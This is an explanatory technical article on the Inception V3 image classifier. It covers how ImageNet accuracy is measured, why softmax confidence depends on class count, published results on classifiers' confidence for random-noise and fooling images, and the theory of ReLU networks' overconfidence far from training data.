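# Inception V3 on noise images, and whether high benchmark accuracy implies reliability

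## Inception V3, what its test score measures, and three kinds of noise input

Inception V3 is a neural network that assigns an image one of 1,000 labels, such as "suspension bridge" or "miniature poodle". Researchers at Google and a co-author at University College London introduced it in December 2015, when it set a new record on the field's standard test. It labels slightly more than three-quarters of test photographs correctly. It also assigns labels to random static, which depicts nothing, and its accuracy falls steeply when random noise is added to ordinary photographs. Both effects can occur without an attacker. People often choose a classifier by its test score, so these effects bear on how far a high score justifies relying on a classifier when its inputs no longer resemble the test photographs.

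### The ImageNet test

The test uses the set of ImageNet photographs that the organisers of a yearly contest settled on in 2012. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers collected them. They searched Flickr and other image search engines for the names of 1,000 classes of object, in several languages, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to vote on whether each picture showed the object named. No class contains another, though many are similar (120 are breeds of dog), and each photograph has exactly one label. This gave 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for a final test. The organisers split the validation and test photographs at random from one pool. Because they kept the test labels secret, researchers usually report results on the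 validation set.

Two scores are in common use. Top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the classifier's highest-ranked class matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among the five highest-ranked classes. Top-5 is more lenient when a photograph shows several objects but the label names only one, such as a picture of a desk, a keyboard and a mouse labelled "mouse".

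### From pixels to a label

*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) sets the network's input at 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers. Most of the computation after that is convolution, which slides a small grid of weights, often 3×3, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid called a feature map. Training sets the weights. Typically, some grids of weights in the early layers come to respond to edges or patches of colour, and later layers respond to combinations of the earlier layers' outputs.

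Two operations follow a convolution. Batch normalisation rescales the values in each feature map to a standard mean and spread, which steadies training. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every negative value with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. When Szegedy and colleagues removed the ReLU between two stacked convolutions in one control experiment, accuracy settled at 76.2% instead of 77.2%.

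Pooling layers shrink the maps by keeping only the maximum or the average of each patch. Inception modules run several convolutions of different sizes in parallel on the same input and stack the results. To save computation, the designers replaced each 5×5 convolution with two consecutive 3×3 convolutions, which use 18 weights instead of 25. The network has fewer than 25 million parameters, and after 42 layers it has turned the photograph into an 8×8 grid with 2,048 values at each position. A final pooling step reduces the grid to 2,048 numbers, from which a linear layer computes a raw score, called a logit, for each of the 1,000 classes.

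A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If z(k) is the logit of class k, its probability is

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(1000))].

Every exponential is positive and the 1,000 shares add up to one, whatever the input. Barring an exact tie, one class therefore has the largest share, and that class is the label. The model has no output for "none of these". The probabilities also don't depend on the overall level of the logits, because adding 10 to all of them multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount. An image with low logits for every class therefore gets the same probabilities as an image with high logits for every class if the gaps between the logits are the same.

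A classifier that writes its answer as text can name something outside the list of classes, which a softmax classifier cannot do. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave language models that accept images the full list of 1,000 class names and told them to choose one. The models sometimes replied with a name that was not on the list, and the researchers had to map these replies to the nearest listed class to score them.

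### A label can come with very little confidence

The largest of the 1,000 probabilities is the network's confidence. That the softmax always yields a label tells us nothing about how large this number is, and the number depends heavily on how many classes there are. Suppose that one logit leads all the others by an amount d, and that the others are equal. With K classes,

confidence = exp(d) / (exp(d) + K − 1).

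If the largest logit leads the others by 4.5 and the others are equal, the confidence depends on the number of classes. Since exp(4.5) is about 90, the confidence is 90/(90 + 9), or 0.91, with ten classes and 90/(90 + 999), or 0.083, with 1,000. The label is the same, but the first output looks nearly certain and the second looks like a guess. With 1,000 classes, the lead would have to be about 9.2 to reach 0.91. An observer who feeds static to Inception V3 and reads the label "jellyfish" therefore learns only which logit was largest. A program that accepts only labels with confidence above 0.5 would reject "jellyfish" if its lead were 4.5 and the other logits were equal.

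The example is simplified, since real logits are never all equal below the top one. For a given lead over the runner-up, confidence is lowest when all the other logits equal the runner-up's. If most of the other 998 logits are much lower, they add little to the denominator and the confidence rises above 0.083. The size of the leads on static has to be measured.

The training of Inception V3 does include one device aimed at overconfidence. The usual training loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gives to the correct class. This loss keeps falling as the correct logit pulls further ahead, and no finite lead brings it to its minimum, so training pushes for ever larger leads. Szegedy and colleagues thought this would encourage overfitting and leave the network less able to adapt. They introduced label smoothing, which changes the target. A share ε of the target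 probability goes to all classes equally, and the remaining 1 − ε goes to the correct one. They set ε to 0.1. With 1,000 classes, the correct class then has a target of 0.9001 and every other class a target of 0.0001, and the loss is lowest at a lead of ln(9,001), about 9.1. (With ten classes the same ε gives targets of 0.91 and 0.01 and a best lead of about 4.5, which are the figures of the worked example.)

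Label smoothing raised accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. It is at best an indirect guard against confident answers to static, because it sets targets only for training photographs, all of which were included after people voted that they showed the named object. No term in the loss concerns images without an object, so the network's response to them is a side effect of what it learned from the photographs.

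### What the accuracy figure is an average of

Several versions of Inception V3 are in circulation, with slightly different scores. The original network of Szegedy and colleagues had a top-1 error of 21.2% and a top-5 error of 5.6% on a single crop of each picture, or accuracies of 78.8% and 94.4%. They computed this on 48,238 validation photographs, after excluding a list of problem images; on all 50,000, the errors were 0.1 to 0.2 points higher. Averaging over 144 crops of each picture cut the top-1 error to 18.77%. Most people now download the version in the software library PyTorch. Its model page, *Inception_v3*, gives errors equivalent to accuracies of 77.45% top-1 and 93.56% top-5. The *googlenet-v3-pytorch* page of OpenVINO, another software toolkit, lists 77.69% and 93.7% for the PyTorch implementation. *MAPS* (2026), a study that probes vision models with synthetic 3D scenes, lists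 77.29% top-1. Different ways of resizing and cropping the pictures would be enough to explain gaps of this size.

The best ImageNet classifiers in 2026 reach about 91% top-1 accuracy. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) measured 91.33% for EVA-02 in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. The top score has changed little for some years, and the largest models had already passed 90% by 2022, when Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed their remaining mistakes in *When does dough become a bagel?*

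All these figures are benchmark accuracies, meaning the share of correct labels on held-out images drawn in the same way as the training images. In the notation of *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), p is the distribution of natural images from which the training data came, and the error set E is the set of all images that the classifier gets wrong. Benchmark accuracy is the probability that an image drawn from p falls outside E. A test on 50,000 photographs estimates this probability to within about 0.4 percentage points either way for a network at 78%. If q is a different distribution, such as the same photographs with noise added, accuracy under q is the probability that an image drawn from q falls outside E. The network and the definition of E are unchanged, but q assigns high probability to different images than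 p does. High accuracy under p therefore doesn't determine how the network behaves on images that p almost never produces.

Even within p, an average can hide large differences between classes. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.94%, the first published result below the 5.1% that Russakovsky and colleagues had estimated for a trained human annotator. The same network's top-5 error on the class "letter opener" was 49%. Its designers warned that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes the wider point that ImageNet gains imply better image classification in general only under certain validity conditions.

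The score also depends on how the photographs were labelled. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test photographs by hand and found five wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set with trained annotators and revised class definitions, and found that about 12% of the labels were wrong. Part of that gap probably comes from the stricter definitions. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI that accepts images, scored 72.54% on the original labels, which is lower than Inception V3's score, though the two were tested on slightly different selections of photographs. The corrected labels raised GPT-5.4's score by 5.1 points. They raised the score of EVA-02, which had trained on ImageNet's own labels, by only 0.05 points. Some of a specialised classifier's lead on this benchmark therefore comes from learning to reproduce the results of one labelling process.

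The annotators found no object from any of the 1,000 classes in 3.8% of the validation photographs, and static contains no such object either. The standard score still counts one label as correct for each of these photographs, and it would count a refusal as an error. Benchmark accuracy therefore gives no credit for expressing doubt. To a user, a reliable model is one that gives correct answers on the inputs that come up in use, and signals doubt or refuses when no correct answer exists.

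### Static, noisy photographs and fooling images

Discussions of classifiers and "noise" conflate inputs that call for different responses. The most common ingredient is Gaussian noise. For each colour value of each pixel, a program draws a random number from a bell curve centred on zero and adds it to the value. The standard deviation σ sets the strength of the noise. On a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, σ = 0.1 means that about two thirds of the values move by less than 0.1, or about 25 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The scale needs to be stated because PyTorch's version of Inception V3 divides pixel values by roughly 0.23 before they enter the network, so σ = 0.1 in the picture becomes about 0.44 at the first layer.

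A noisy photograph is a photograph with such noise added, and its correct label is still the object shown. Ford and colleagues explicitly assume that the noise doesn't change the label, which is reasonable as long as a person can still see the object. A classifier that labels a grainy panda as a panda is right, and high confidence is appropriate. If it can no longer recognize the panda, it should at least lower its confidence.

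A pure noise input consists only of random pixel values. It has no correct label, so every confident answer is wrong. The model should either refuse to answer or give nearly equal probabilities to all classes, which means about 0.001 each for 1,000 classes. There is no sharp boundary between a noisy image and pure noise. As σ grows, the panda disappears, and at some point the right response changes from "panda" to doubt. That point depends on what a careful viewer can still recognise rather than on a formula.

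Fooling images also show nothing recognisable, and the proper response to them is the same as for static. To make one, someone repeatedly alters an image, keeping the changes that raise the network's probability for a chosen class, until the confidence is high. Success proves that there are meaningless images which the network labels with near certainty, but not that random static is likely to produce one. An adversarial example, by contrast, is a real photograph that someone has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. The object in it is still visible, and its original label is still correct.

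Pure noise and fooling images are both out-of-distribution inputs, meaning that the process behind the training data would almost never produce them. People voting on whether a picture shows a poodle, for example, would reject static. Whether a noisy photograph is out of distribution is a matter of degree, since Flickr pictures often have some grain but rarely the heavy noise that researchers add in tests. An out-of-distribution image can still have a correct label. A very noisy photograph of a panda does, even though it is far from anything in the training set, while the 3.8% of validation photographs without a valid class came through ImageNet's own collection process.

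## Classifiers given pure noise: which label, and with what confidence

Most measurements of classifiers' confidence on random pixels come from small networks that choose among ten classes, and these networks are often 80% or 90% confident. Fewer measurements exist for networks with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Those networks are mostly much less confident, and the lowest measurements come from the Inception family. The common claim that strong image classifiers are confident on pure noise is therefore well supported for small networks but has very little support for Inception V3.

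### Networks with ten or a hundred classes

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested classifiers on "rubbish class" examples, their term for inputs that belong to none of a classifier's categories. For MNIST, a collection of 28×28 grey images of handwritten digits, they made 10,000 noise images by drawing each pixel value from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They counted an error whenever any digit got a probability above 0.5. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, made this error on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8% on the errors. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck", they made 1,000 colour noise images in the same way. A convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 93.4% on these images and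 an average confidence of 84.4% on the errors.

Softmax regression, which has no hidden layers, still erred on 59.8% of the noise images, so depth was not the cause. Goodfellow and his co-authors also replaced the maxout network's softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit. These outputs can all be near zero at once, but the error rate fell only to 68%. A radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored point, made no errors. They attributed the errors to nearly linear networks, in which the logits move further apart as inputs get further from the training data.

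This noise is much more extreme than static on a screen. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, as they usually do for MNIST, only about a third of the values drawn from that bell curve are valid. Half are below 0 and about a sixth are above 1.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, averaged the confidence over all noise images, not only those above 0.5. Their MNIST network averaged 91% on Gaussian noise and 83% on uniform noise, in which every value within a range is equally likely. A larger convolutional network averaged 77% on Gaussian noise, both when trained on CIFAR-10 and when trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the Gaussian noise only as "random normal noise", so its strength is unknown. The MNIST network was similarly confident on pictures of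 printed letters, where it averaged 92%, and on real digits that it misread, where it averaged 86%. The CIFAR-100 network, however, was more confident on noise than on photographs of unfamiliar scenes, where it averaged 56%.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) tested classifiers on smoothed noise. Half of the noise images were training images with their pixels shuffled, and half were uniform noise. They blurred every image with a Gaussian filter, which turns static into soft blotches, then stretched the pixel values back to the full range from 0 to 1. Mean confidence on this noise was 0.463 for the MNIST network and 0.825 for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 0.991 and 0.949 on their test images. Both networks were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that already reduces overconfidence.

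Grezes (2023), in *Finite Gaussian Neurons*, tested an MNIST network with two layers of 64 units on images of random pixels and on MNIST digits whose pixels had been shuffled but not blurred. The shuffled digits have the same brightness and contrast as real ones. The network still classified most images of each kind with confidence above 0.5, so unusual overall brightness cannot fully explain this small network's confidence either.

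### Inception and other networks with 1,000 classes

Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2019), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, gave 100 images of random noise to Inception-v4, a larger successor of Inception V3 that chooses among the same 1,000 classes. They don't describe how they generated the noise. The leading class was "kite" (in ImageNet, the bird of prey) with an average probability of 0.0836, followed by "envelope" with 0.0314. The top five classes together averaged 0.196. Hechtlinger et al. rightly considered this a failing, since a uniform guess would give five classes only 0.005 in total, but it is mild compared with the MNIST results.

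Individual images could have received confident answers even though "kite" averaged only 0.084. The reported "standard error" for "kite" is 0.028, which over 100 images would mean a standard deviation of 0.28 between images. A probability that averages 0.084 can vary that much only if about eight images got nearly 100% for "kite" and the rest got almost nothing. More likely, 0.028 is itself the standard deviation between images. In that case, "kite" mostly stayed between 0.03 and 0.14 and led in nearly every image, so the mean confidence in the top label was close to 0.084.

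*Deceiving neural networks with noise*, an unsigned blog post that is apparently a translation, reports the most direct test of Inception V3. The test ran 1,000 noise images through five pretrained ImageNet classifiers from PyTorch's library. One is labelled only "inception", which in that library most likely means V3. Its mean confidence was 0.020 and its highest on any image was 0.199. The other four were more confident, up to a mean of 0.409 and a maximum of 0.868 for DenseNet. The test is flawed for Inception in particular, because the code crops every image to 224×224 pixels and Inception V3 expects 299×299.

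Neither source is a sound measurement of Inception V3, though in both, Inception-family networks classify static with low confidence. Anyone with a copy of Inception V3 could check its confidence on static in a few minutes.

| Source | Network | Classes | Noise | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | Maxout, MNIST | 10 | Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | above 0.5 on 98.35% of images; mean on those 0.928 |
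| Goodfellow and colleagues | Convolutional maxout, CIFAR-10 | 10 | same | above 0.5 on 93.4% of images; mean on those 0.844 |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | Fully connected, MNIST | 10 | Gaussian; uniform | mean 0.91; 0.83 |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | Wide residual, CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100 | 10; 100 | Gaussian | mean 0.77; 0.77 |
| Hein and colleagues | LeNet, MNIST | 10 | blurred and rescaled | mean 0.463 |
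| Hein and colleagues | Residual, SVHN (house numbers); CIFAR-10 | 10 | same | mean 0.720; 0.825 |
| Hein and colleagues | Residual, CIFAR-100 | 100 | same | mean 0.614 |
| Hechtlinger and colleagues | Inception-v4 | 1,000 | "random noise" | mean for "kite" 0.084 |
| *Deceiving neural networks with noise* | "inception", probably V3 | 1,000 | nearly uniform | mean 0.020 |
| *Deceiving neural networks with noise* | AlexNet; VGG16; ResNet-18; DenseNet | 1,000 | same | mean 0.147; 0.227; 0.328; 0.409 |

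Whether 0.4 counts as confident depends on how much confidence a network gives to ordinary photographs. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, set a confidence threshold that 95% of ImageNet photographs pass. The threshold was 0.38 for both ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (a newer kind of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). Each network needs its own threshold, but if 0.38 is roughly right for the five networks in the blog post, it would reject all of Inception's answers to static and accept about half of DenseNet's.

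The same paper repeats the general claim, stating in its introduction that deep classifiers are known to make very confident predictions on unrelated inputs. It cites Hendrycks and Gimpel and Hein and colleagues, but the image classifiers in those two studies had at most 100 classes. All the ImageNet networks in the table date from before 2018, so the figures don't carry over to the best classifiers of 2026. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that many methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs to ImageNet classifiers struggled with simple synthetic images, which is a reason not to assume that newer networks handle static well.

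### What changes the figure

Confidence depends heavily on the number of classes. In the earlier worked example, a lead of 4.5 with 1,000 classes gave almost exactly Inception-v4's confidence of 0.084. The same lead with ten classes gave almost exactly the 0.91 that Hendrycks and Gimpel measured on MNIST. Much of the gap between MNIST networks and Inception-v4 could therefore come from the number of classes, even if the networks respond equally strongly to noise.

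Class count alone doesn't determine confidence, though. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured 77% confidence with both ten and 100 classes, which takes a lead of about 3.4 with ten classes and 5.8 with 100. The five networks in the blog post all had 1,000 classes and were given the same kind of noise, yet their mean confidences correspond to leads from about 3.0 for Inception to 6.5 for DenseNet. Confidence didn't follow accuracy in that group either. AlexNet, by far the least accurate of the five on ImageNet, was less confident than every network except Inception.

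Label smoothing may explain part of Inception's low confidence on static, because it reduces the pressure in training towards large weights, which would also spread the logits on static. *On Mixup Training* (2019) compared several ways of softening the training targets and found that label smoothing generally reduced overconfidence. But those were calibration tests, which compare confidence with accuracy on images that, unlike static, have a correct label. Isolating the effect on static would require training the same architecture with and without label smoothing and testing both versions on the same noise.

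The mean and spread of the noise also matter, as does where in the program it is added. Because of PyTorch's rescaling, Gaussian noise added before preprocessing is more than four times as strong at the first layer as noise with the same stated standard deviation added afterward.

Clipping, which sets all values below 0 to 0 and all values above 1 to 1, changes the noise again. Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 ends up with a mean of about 0.32 and a standard deviation of about 0.40, and half of its values become pure black. Converting noise to whole numbers can instead make it almost uniform. The code in the blog post does this by multiplying Gaussian noise by 255 and storing the result in a format that holds only 0 to 255, so values outside that range wrap around and 300, for example, becomes 44.

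Hein and colleagues tested the effect of noise strength by multiplying uniform noise images by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. This always succeeded, consistent with a theorem in the same paper about ReLU networks. The median factor was 1.5 on MNIST, 8.1 on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 on SVHN. Most of the scaled inputs were far too bright to be valid images, but after clipping to the valid range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of them, depending on the dataset, still got a confidence above 95%. Multiplying by 8.1 and then clipping sets about 88% of the values to full brightness, so a typical CIFAR-10 input would be almost white with scattered coloured specks. The clipped inputs are valid images with random content, but they come from a search over the scaling factor and look nothing like television static.

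Resizing and blurring change the texture of a noise image. Halving its width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels halves the standard deviation of the pixel values, and enlarging an image makes neighbouring pixels more alike. A confidence reported on "noise" is close to meaningless without a description of how the noise was generated and processed. For MNIST alone, published mean confidences range from 0.463 to 0.91, though the networks differed as well as the noise.

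### Why static collects in a few classes

In the blog post, ResNet-18 labelled all 1,000 noise images "jellyfish". VGG16 put 978 into one class and AlexNet 942. One might expect independent random images to scatter over the classes, but a simple model explains why they don't. Write each pixel value as μ + σε, where μ is the mean of the noise, σ its standard deviation and ε a fresh random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a classifier that only takes weighted sums, the logit of class k is

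z(k) = b(k) + μ × (sum of the weights of class k) + σ × (sum of each weight times its own ε),

where b(k) is a constant that training sets for the class. Only the last term differs between noise images. If the other two terms put "jellyfish" far enough ahead, the random term almost never changes the winner.

The pooling layers in a deep network have an effect similar to that of a weighted sum. Inception V3's last pooling step averages each of 2,048 features over an 8×8 grid. Each position receives a different patch of static with the same statistics. If the 64 patches were independent, the average would vary an eighth as much as a single position. The patches overlap, so the true reduction is smaller, but the final layer still receives nearly the same 2,048 numbers for every noise image. The label then depends on random variation only where the leading logits are close together. This fits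 Inception's results in the blog post, where its mean confidence was 0.020 and its labels spread over 55 classes, the seven most frequent of which covered about 70% of the images.

The label assigned to noise depends on the network and on the noise. Of the MNIST noise images that Goodfellow and his co-authors counted as errors, 45.3% were classified as 5 and none as 8. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) gave one million noise images to a different MNIST network, which classified most of them as 8. They suggested that 8 shares a lot of structure with the other digits.

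The classifier's output varies little between noise images, but the variation is systematic. Borji and Lin averaged all the noise images given the same label, and for the digits 0 to 7 the averages visibly resembled the digit. They then classified real test digits by the best-matching average and got 25.8% right, compared with 10% for guessing. A noise image labelled 3 therefore tends to have slightly brighter pixels where the strokes of a 3 would be, although the difference is too faint to see in a single image.

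Borji and Lin also tested ImageNet classifiers on noise. GoogLeNet, the first Inception network, gave all one million images the same label, while ResNet-152 used 436 of the 1,000 classes. Borji and Lin built the noise from small wave patterns rather than independent pixels, and tested 32×32 images on networks trained at 224×224, so the result is only a rough guide to ordinary static.

Because of this clustering, a thousand images from one noise recipe produce nearly the same activity in the last layers, so they are closer to one repeated test than to a thousand independent ones. The clustering also weakens a plausible safeguard for video systems, which is to accept a label only after it recurs over several frames. With ResNet-18, such a system would accept "jellyfish" whenever the camera produced static.

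### Fooling images come from a search

The best-known evidence that networks give confident answers to noise comes from images evolved to get such answers. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) reports in its abstract that a network can label white noise static a lion with certainty. That static came from an evolutionary search that started from uniformly random pixel values and worked on all the classes at once. With an MNIST network, the search took fewer than 50 generations to produce, for every digit, unrecognisable images that the network classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

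The same search was much less successful against AlexNet, the paper's ImageNet classifier. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, and only 45 classes had an image at 99% or more. In the blog post, AlexNet's confidence on unoptimised noise averaged 14.7% and never exceeded 32.9%. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because the search has to reach a specific class, while plain noise can favour any class. They do suggest that images of static that AlexNet labels with near certainty exist but are very rare among random ones.

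Goodfellow and colleagues objected that such a search was "overkill", because plain Gaussian noise already fooled their networks, though they allowed that ImageNet might need it. To get a chosen class on CIFAR-10, they took one small step from a noise image in the direction that raises the probability of that class. This always gave at least 50% confidence in "truck", a class that none of their confidently labelled noise images had received, but it worked only 24.7% of the time for "airplane". Hein and colleagues searched for 200 steps and let no value of their blurred noise change by more than 0.3. Mean confidence rose to 1.000 on all four of their datasets. A network can thus give moderate confidence on typical noise but near-certain answers on nearby images, which matters if someone is choosing the inputs.

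Regular patterns fooled AlexNet more easily than static. In a second version of their search, Nguyen and colleagues evolved small formulas that compute a pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. AlexNet's median confidence reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Many of these images contained a feature of the target class without its overall form, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". The search did worst on cats and dogs. One of their explanations is that ImageNet has so many similar breeds that an image that raises one breed's logit also raises the logits of similar breeds.

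Images without a recognisable object can also get high-confidence labels without any search, if they have more structure than static. Hechtlinger and colleagues gave Inception-v4 eleven paintings by Jackson Pollock, whose best-known works are tangles of dripped paint. The network labelled seven with a probability above 0.5, and its labels included "ant", "coil" and "spider web".

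## Why confidence can grow or fade far from the training data

Hein and colleagues could make every network they tested 99.9% confident by scaling up the pixel values of noise images. A theorem in their paper predicts the same for almost any starting image and almost any network built from ReLUs, including Inception V3. Later experiments found that many networks instead become less confident as images become less familiar. Their outputs move towards what they would be without any information about the image, which for an ImageNet classifier is a probability of about 0.001 for every class. The findings are compatible because an image can be unusual in the size of its pixel values or in its pattern, and the two affect confidence differently.

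### Why the gaps between logits grow

A function is affine if it is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. A ReLU is affine both when it is off and outputs zero and when it is on and passes its input through. If one fixes which ReLUs in a network are on and which are off, the whole network reduces to a single affine function, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. All inputs with the same on-off pattern form one region with flat sides. A network has finitely many ReLUs, so it has finitely many regions, though the number can be astronomical. Within one region, the logits for an input x are

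z(x) = Vx + a,

where V is a matrix with one row of weights for each class and a is a list with one constant for each class. Other regions have other values of V and a.

Hein and colleagues assume that no region's V contains two identical rows. They prove that for almost any input x, the network's confidence in one class at the scaled input tx tends to 1 as t grows without limit.

The proof follows the points tx, which form a ray from the origin. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points stays inside it, so a ray that has left a region can't come back. With finitely many regions, the ray must at some point enter one that it never leaves. From there on, V and a are fixed, and the gap between the logits of classes k and j is

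z(k) − z(j) = t × (v(k) − v(j))·x + a(k) − a(j),

where v(k) is the row of V for class k and the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Let k be the class whose row has the largest product with x. The first term is then positive for every other class j and grows in proportion to t, while the constants stay the same. Every gap in favour of k therefore grows without limit, and the softmax gives k a probability that tends to 1. The word "almost" covers the rare inputs for which two rows tie exactly for the largest product.

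For example, suppose a toy network takes two pixels, x1 and x2, as input and has two classes. The logit for "cat" is ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), the logit for "dog" is ReLU(2 − x1), and both pixels have the same brightness t.

| Brightness t | "Cat" logit | "Dog" logit | Label and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | dog, 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | dog, 0.82 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | tie, 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | cat, 0.95 |
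| 5 | 9 | 0 | cat, 0.9999 |

Beyond t = 2 neither ReLU switches again, and "cat" leads by 2t − 1. But if valid brightness runs from 0 to 1, confidence on valid images only falls, from 0.88 to 0.50. It rises toward certainty only outside that range, on inputs that no camera can produce.

The same toy network shows why the theorem needs its condition. Let x1 = t and x2 = −2t. Once t exceeds 2, both ReLUs output zero, both rows of V contain only zeros, and confidence stays at 0.50 however large t becomes. Hein and colleagues could hardly imagine a normally trained network having identical rows unless its output were constant anyway, and they knew of no way to enforce such rows in training. The condition is stricter than necessary, because if two low-ranked classes share a row, the gap between the top class's score and theirs still grows.

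Adjusting the output afterwards doesn't solve the problem. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a number T before the softmax. With T = 100, the gaps between logits are 100 times smaller but still grow in proportion to t, so confidence still approaches 1, only at larger t. Rejecting answers below some confidence threshold fails for the same reason. However, the theorem doesn't specify how far from the data this happens, and that distance is crucial for images.

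This growth also occurs with activation functions other than the ReLU. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained 15 small networks to compute x² for x between −3 and 3. The networks used the GELU, a smooth function similar to the ReLU that is standard in transformers. The outputs of 14 networks grew without limit on both sides of the training range. At x = 200, one of them returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000, because it followed nearly straight lines beyond that range. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves a similar result for ReLU networks with very many units trained by gradient descent, whose predictions become linear along any direction from the origin.

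### Inception V3 at test time

Every step of Inception V3 from the pixels to the logits is affine or piecewise affine. Convolution and average pooling are weighted sums. Max pooling picks the largest of several values, which is affine as long as the same value stays largest, so it only adds regions. Inception modules stack the outputs of parallel branches without changing them. The last step before the softmax is a linear layer in the layer list of Szegedy and colleagues.

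During training, batch normalisation rescales each value by the mean and variance of the current batch of images, which depend on the images, so it is not affine. At test time the network uses fixed means and variances, which makes the step a linear transform, as *Batch Normalization* (2015) notes. In Keras, a widely used software library, *inception_v3.py* applies a convolution, batch normalisation and a ReLU in that order in each basic block. Inception V3 at test time is therefore a piecewise affine function from 268,203 pixel values to 1,000 logits, and the theorem applies to it if the condition on the rows holds.

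The effect of scaling on an image depends on which shade zero represents. Hein and colleagues used pixel values from 0 to 1, so zero was black and scaling made an image brighter. Keras rescales pixels for Inception V3 to values between −1 and 1, so zero is mid-grey and scaling raises the contrast around it. The argument doesn't depend on this choice, because it applies along a straight line from any starting image.

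### Networks whose confidence fades with distance

A radial basis function network, the kind that made no errors on noise in tests by Goodfellow and his co-authors, behaves in the opposite way. It stores the training images x(1), …, x(N) and computes the logit of class k as a sum of terms c(k, l) × exp(−γ × d(l)²), one for each stored image. The distance from the input to stored image l is d(l), c(k, l) is a learned weight, and γ sets how quickly a stored image's influence falls with distance. Far from all the stored images, every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K.

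Hein and colleagues also worked out how far is far enough. Let A be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. All probabilities lie within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest stored image is at least

(1/γ) × ln(A / ln(1 + Kε)).

With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 20 and ε = 0.01, the distance is about 2.3. Every input further away than that gets a confidence between 0.09 and 0.11.

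Hein and colleagues called it a very important open problem to prove something similar for a class of neural networks. One partial answer keeps the ReLU network but averages its predictions over many plausible sets of weights. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that averaging over only the last layer's weights, drawn from a bell curve, is enough. Suppose that in the toy network the lead of "cat" grows by an average of 2 per unit of t, and that this slope has a standard deviation of 2 across draws. About 84% of the draws then have a positive slope and 16% a negative one. At a great distance, nearly every draw gives "cat" a confidence close to 1 or close to 0, so the averaged confidence levels off at about 0.84.

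That confidence is below 1 but well above 0.5, the value that would reflect ignorance. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) objects that such networks can still be overconfident, because the limit is a constant below 1 that need not be an even split. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines the classifier with a second network that estimates whether an input is familiar, and proves that the joint confidence falls as the input moves away from the training data.

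### How much room the pixels leave

Pixel values are bounded, so t can't grow without limit while the image stays valid. Hein and colleagues state that their theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images. Their scaling test, described earlier, measured how large t had to be. For each normally trained network, tested on 10,000 noise images, the table gives the median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence and the share of scaled images that stayed above 95% confidence after clipping.

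| Training data | Median factor | Values beyond white at that factor | Above 95% confidence after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 33% | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 96% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 88% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 90% | 99.8% |

The third column follows from the factor, because a value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and multiplied by 8.1 exceeds 1 with probability 1 − 1/8.1.

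An image's Euclidean distance from black is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. White is the most distant valid image, and it is only about 1.73 times as far from black as typical uniform noise, whatever the number of pixels. The median factor for MNIST lies within that range. For the three colour datasets, confidence reached 99.9% at between 5 and 16 times the distance of any valid image.

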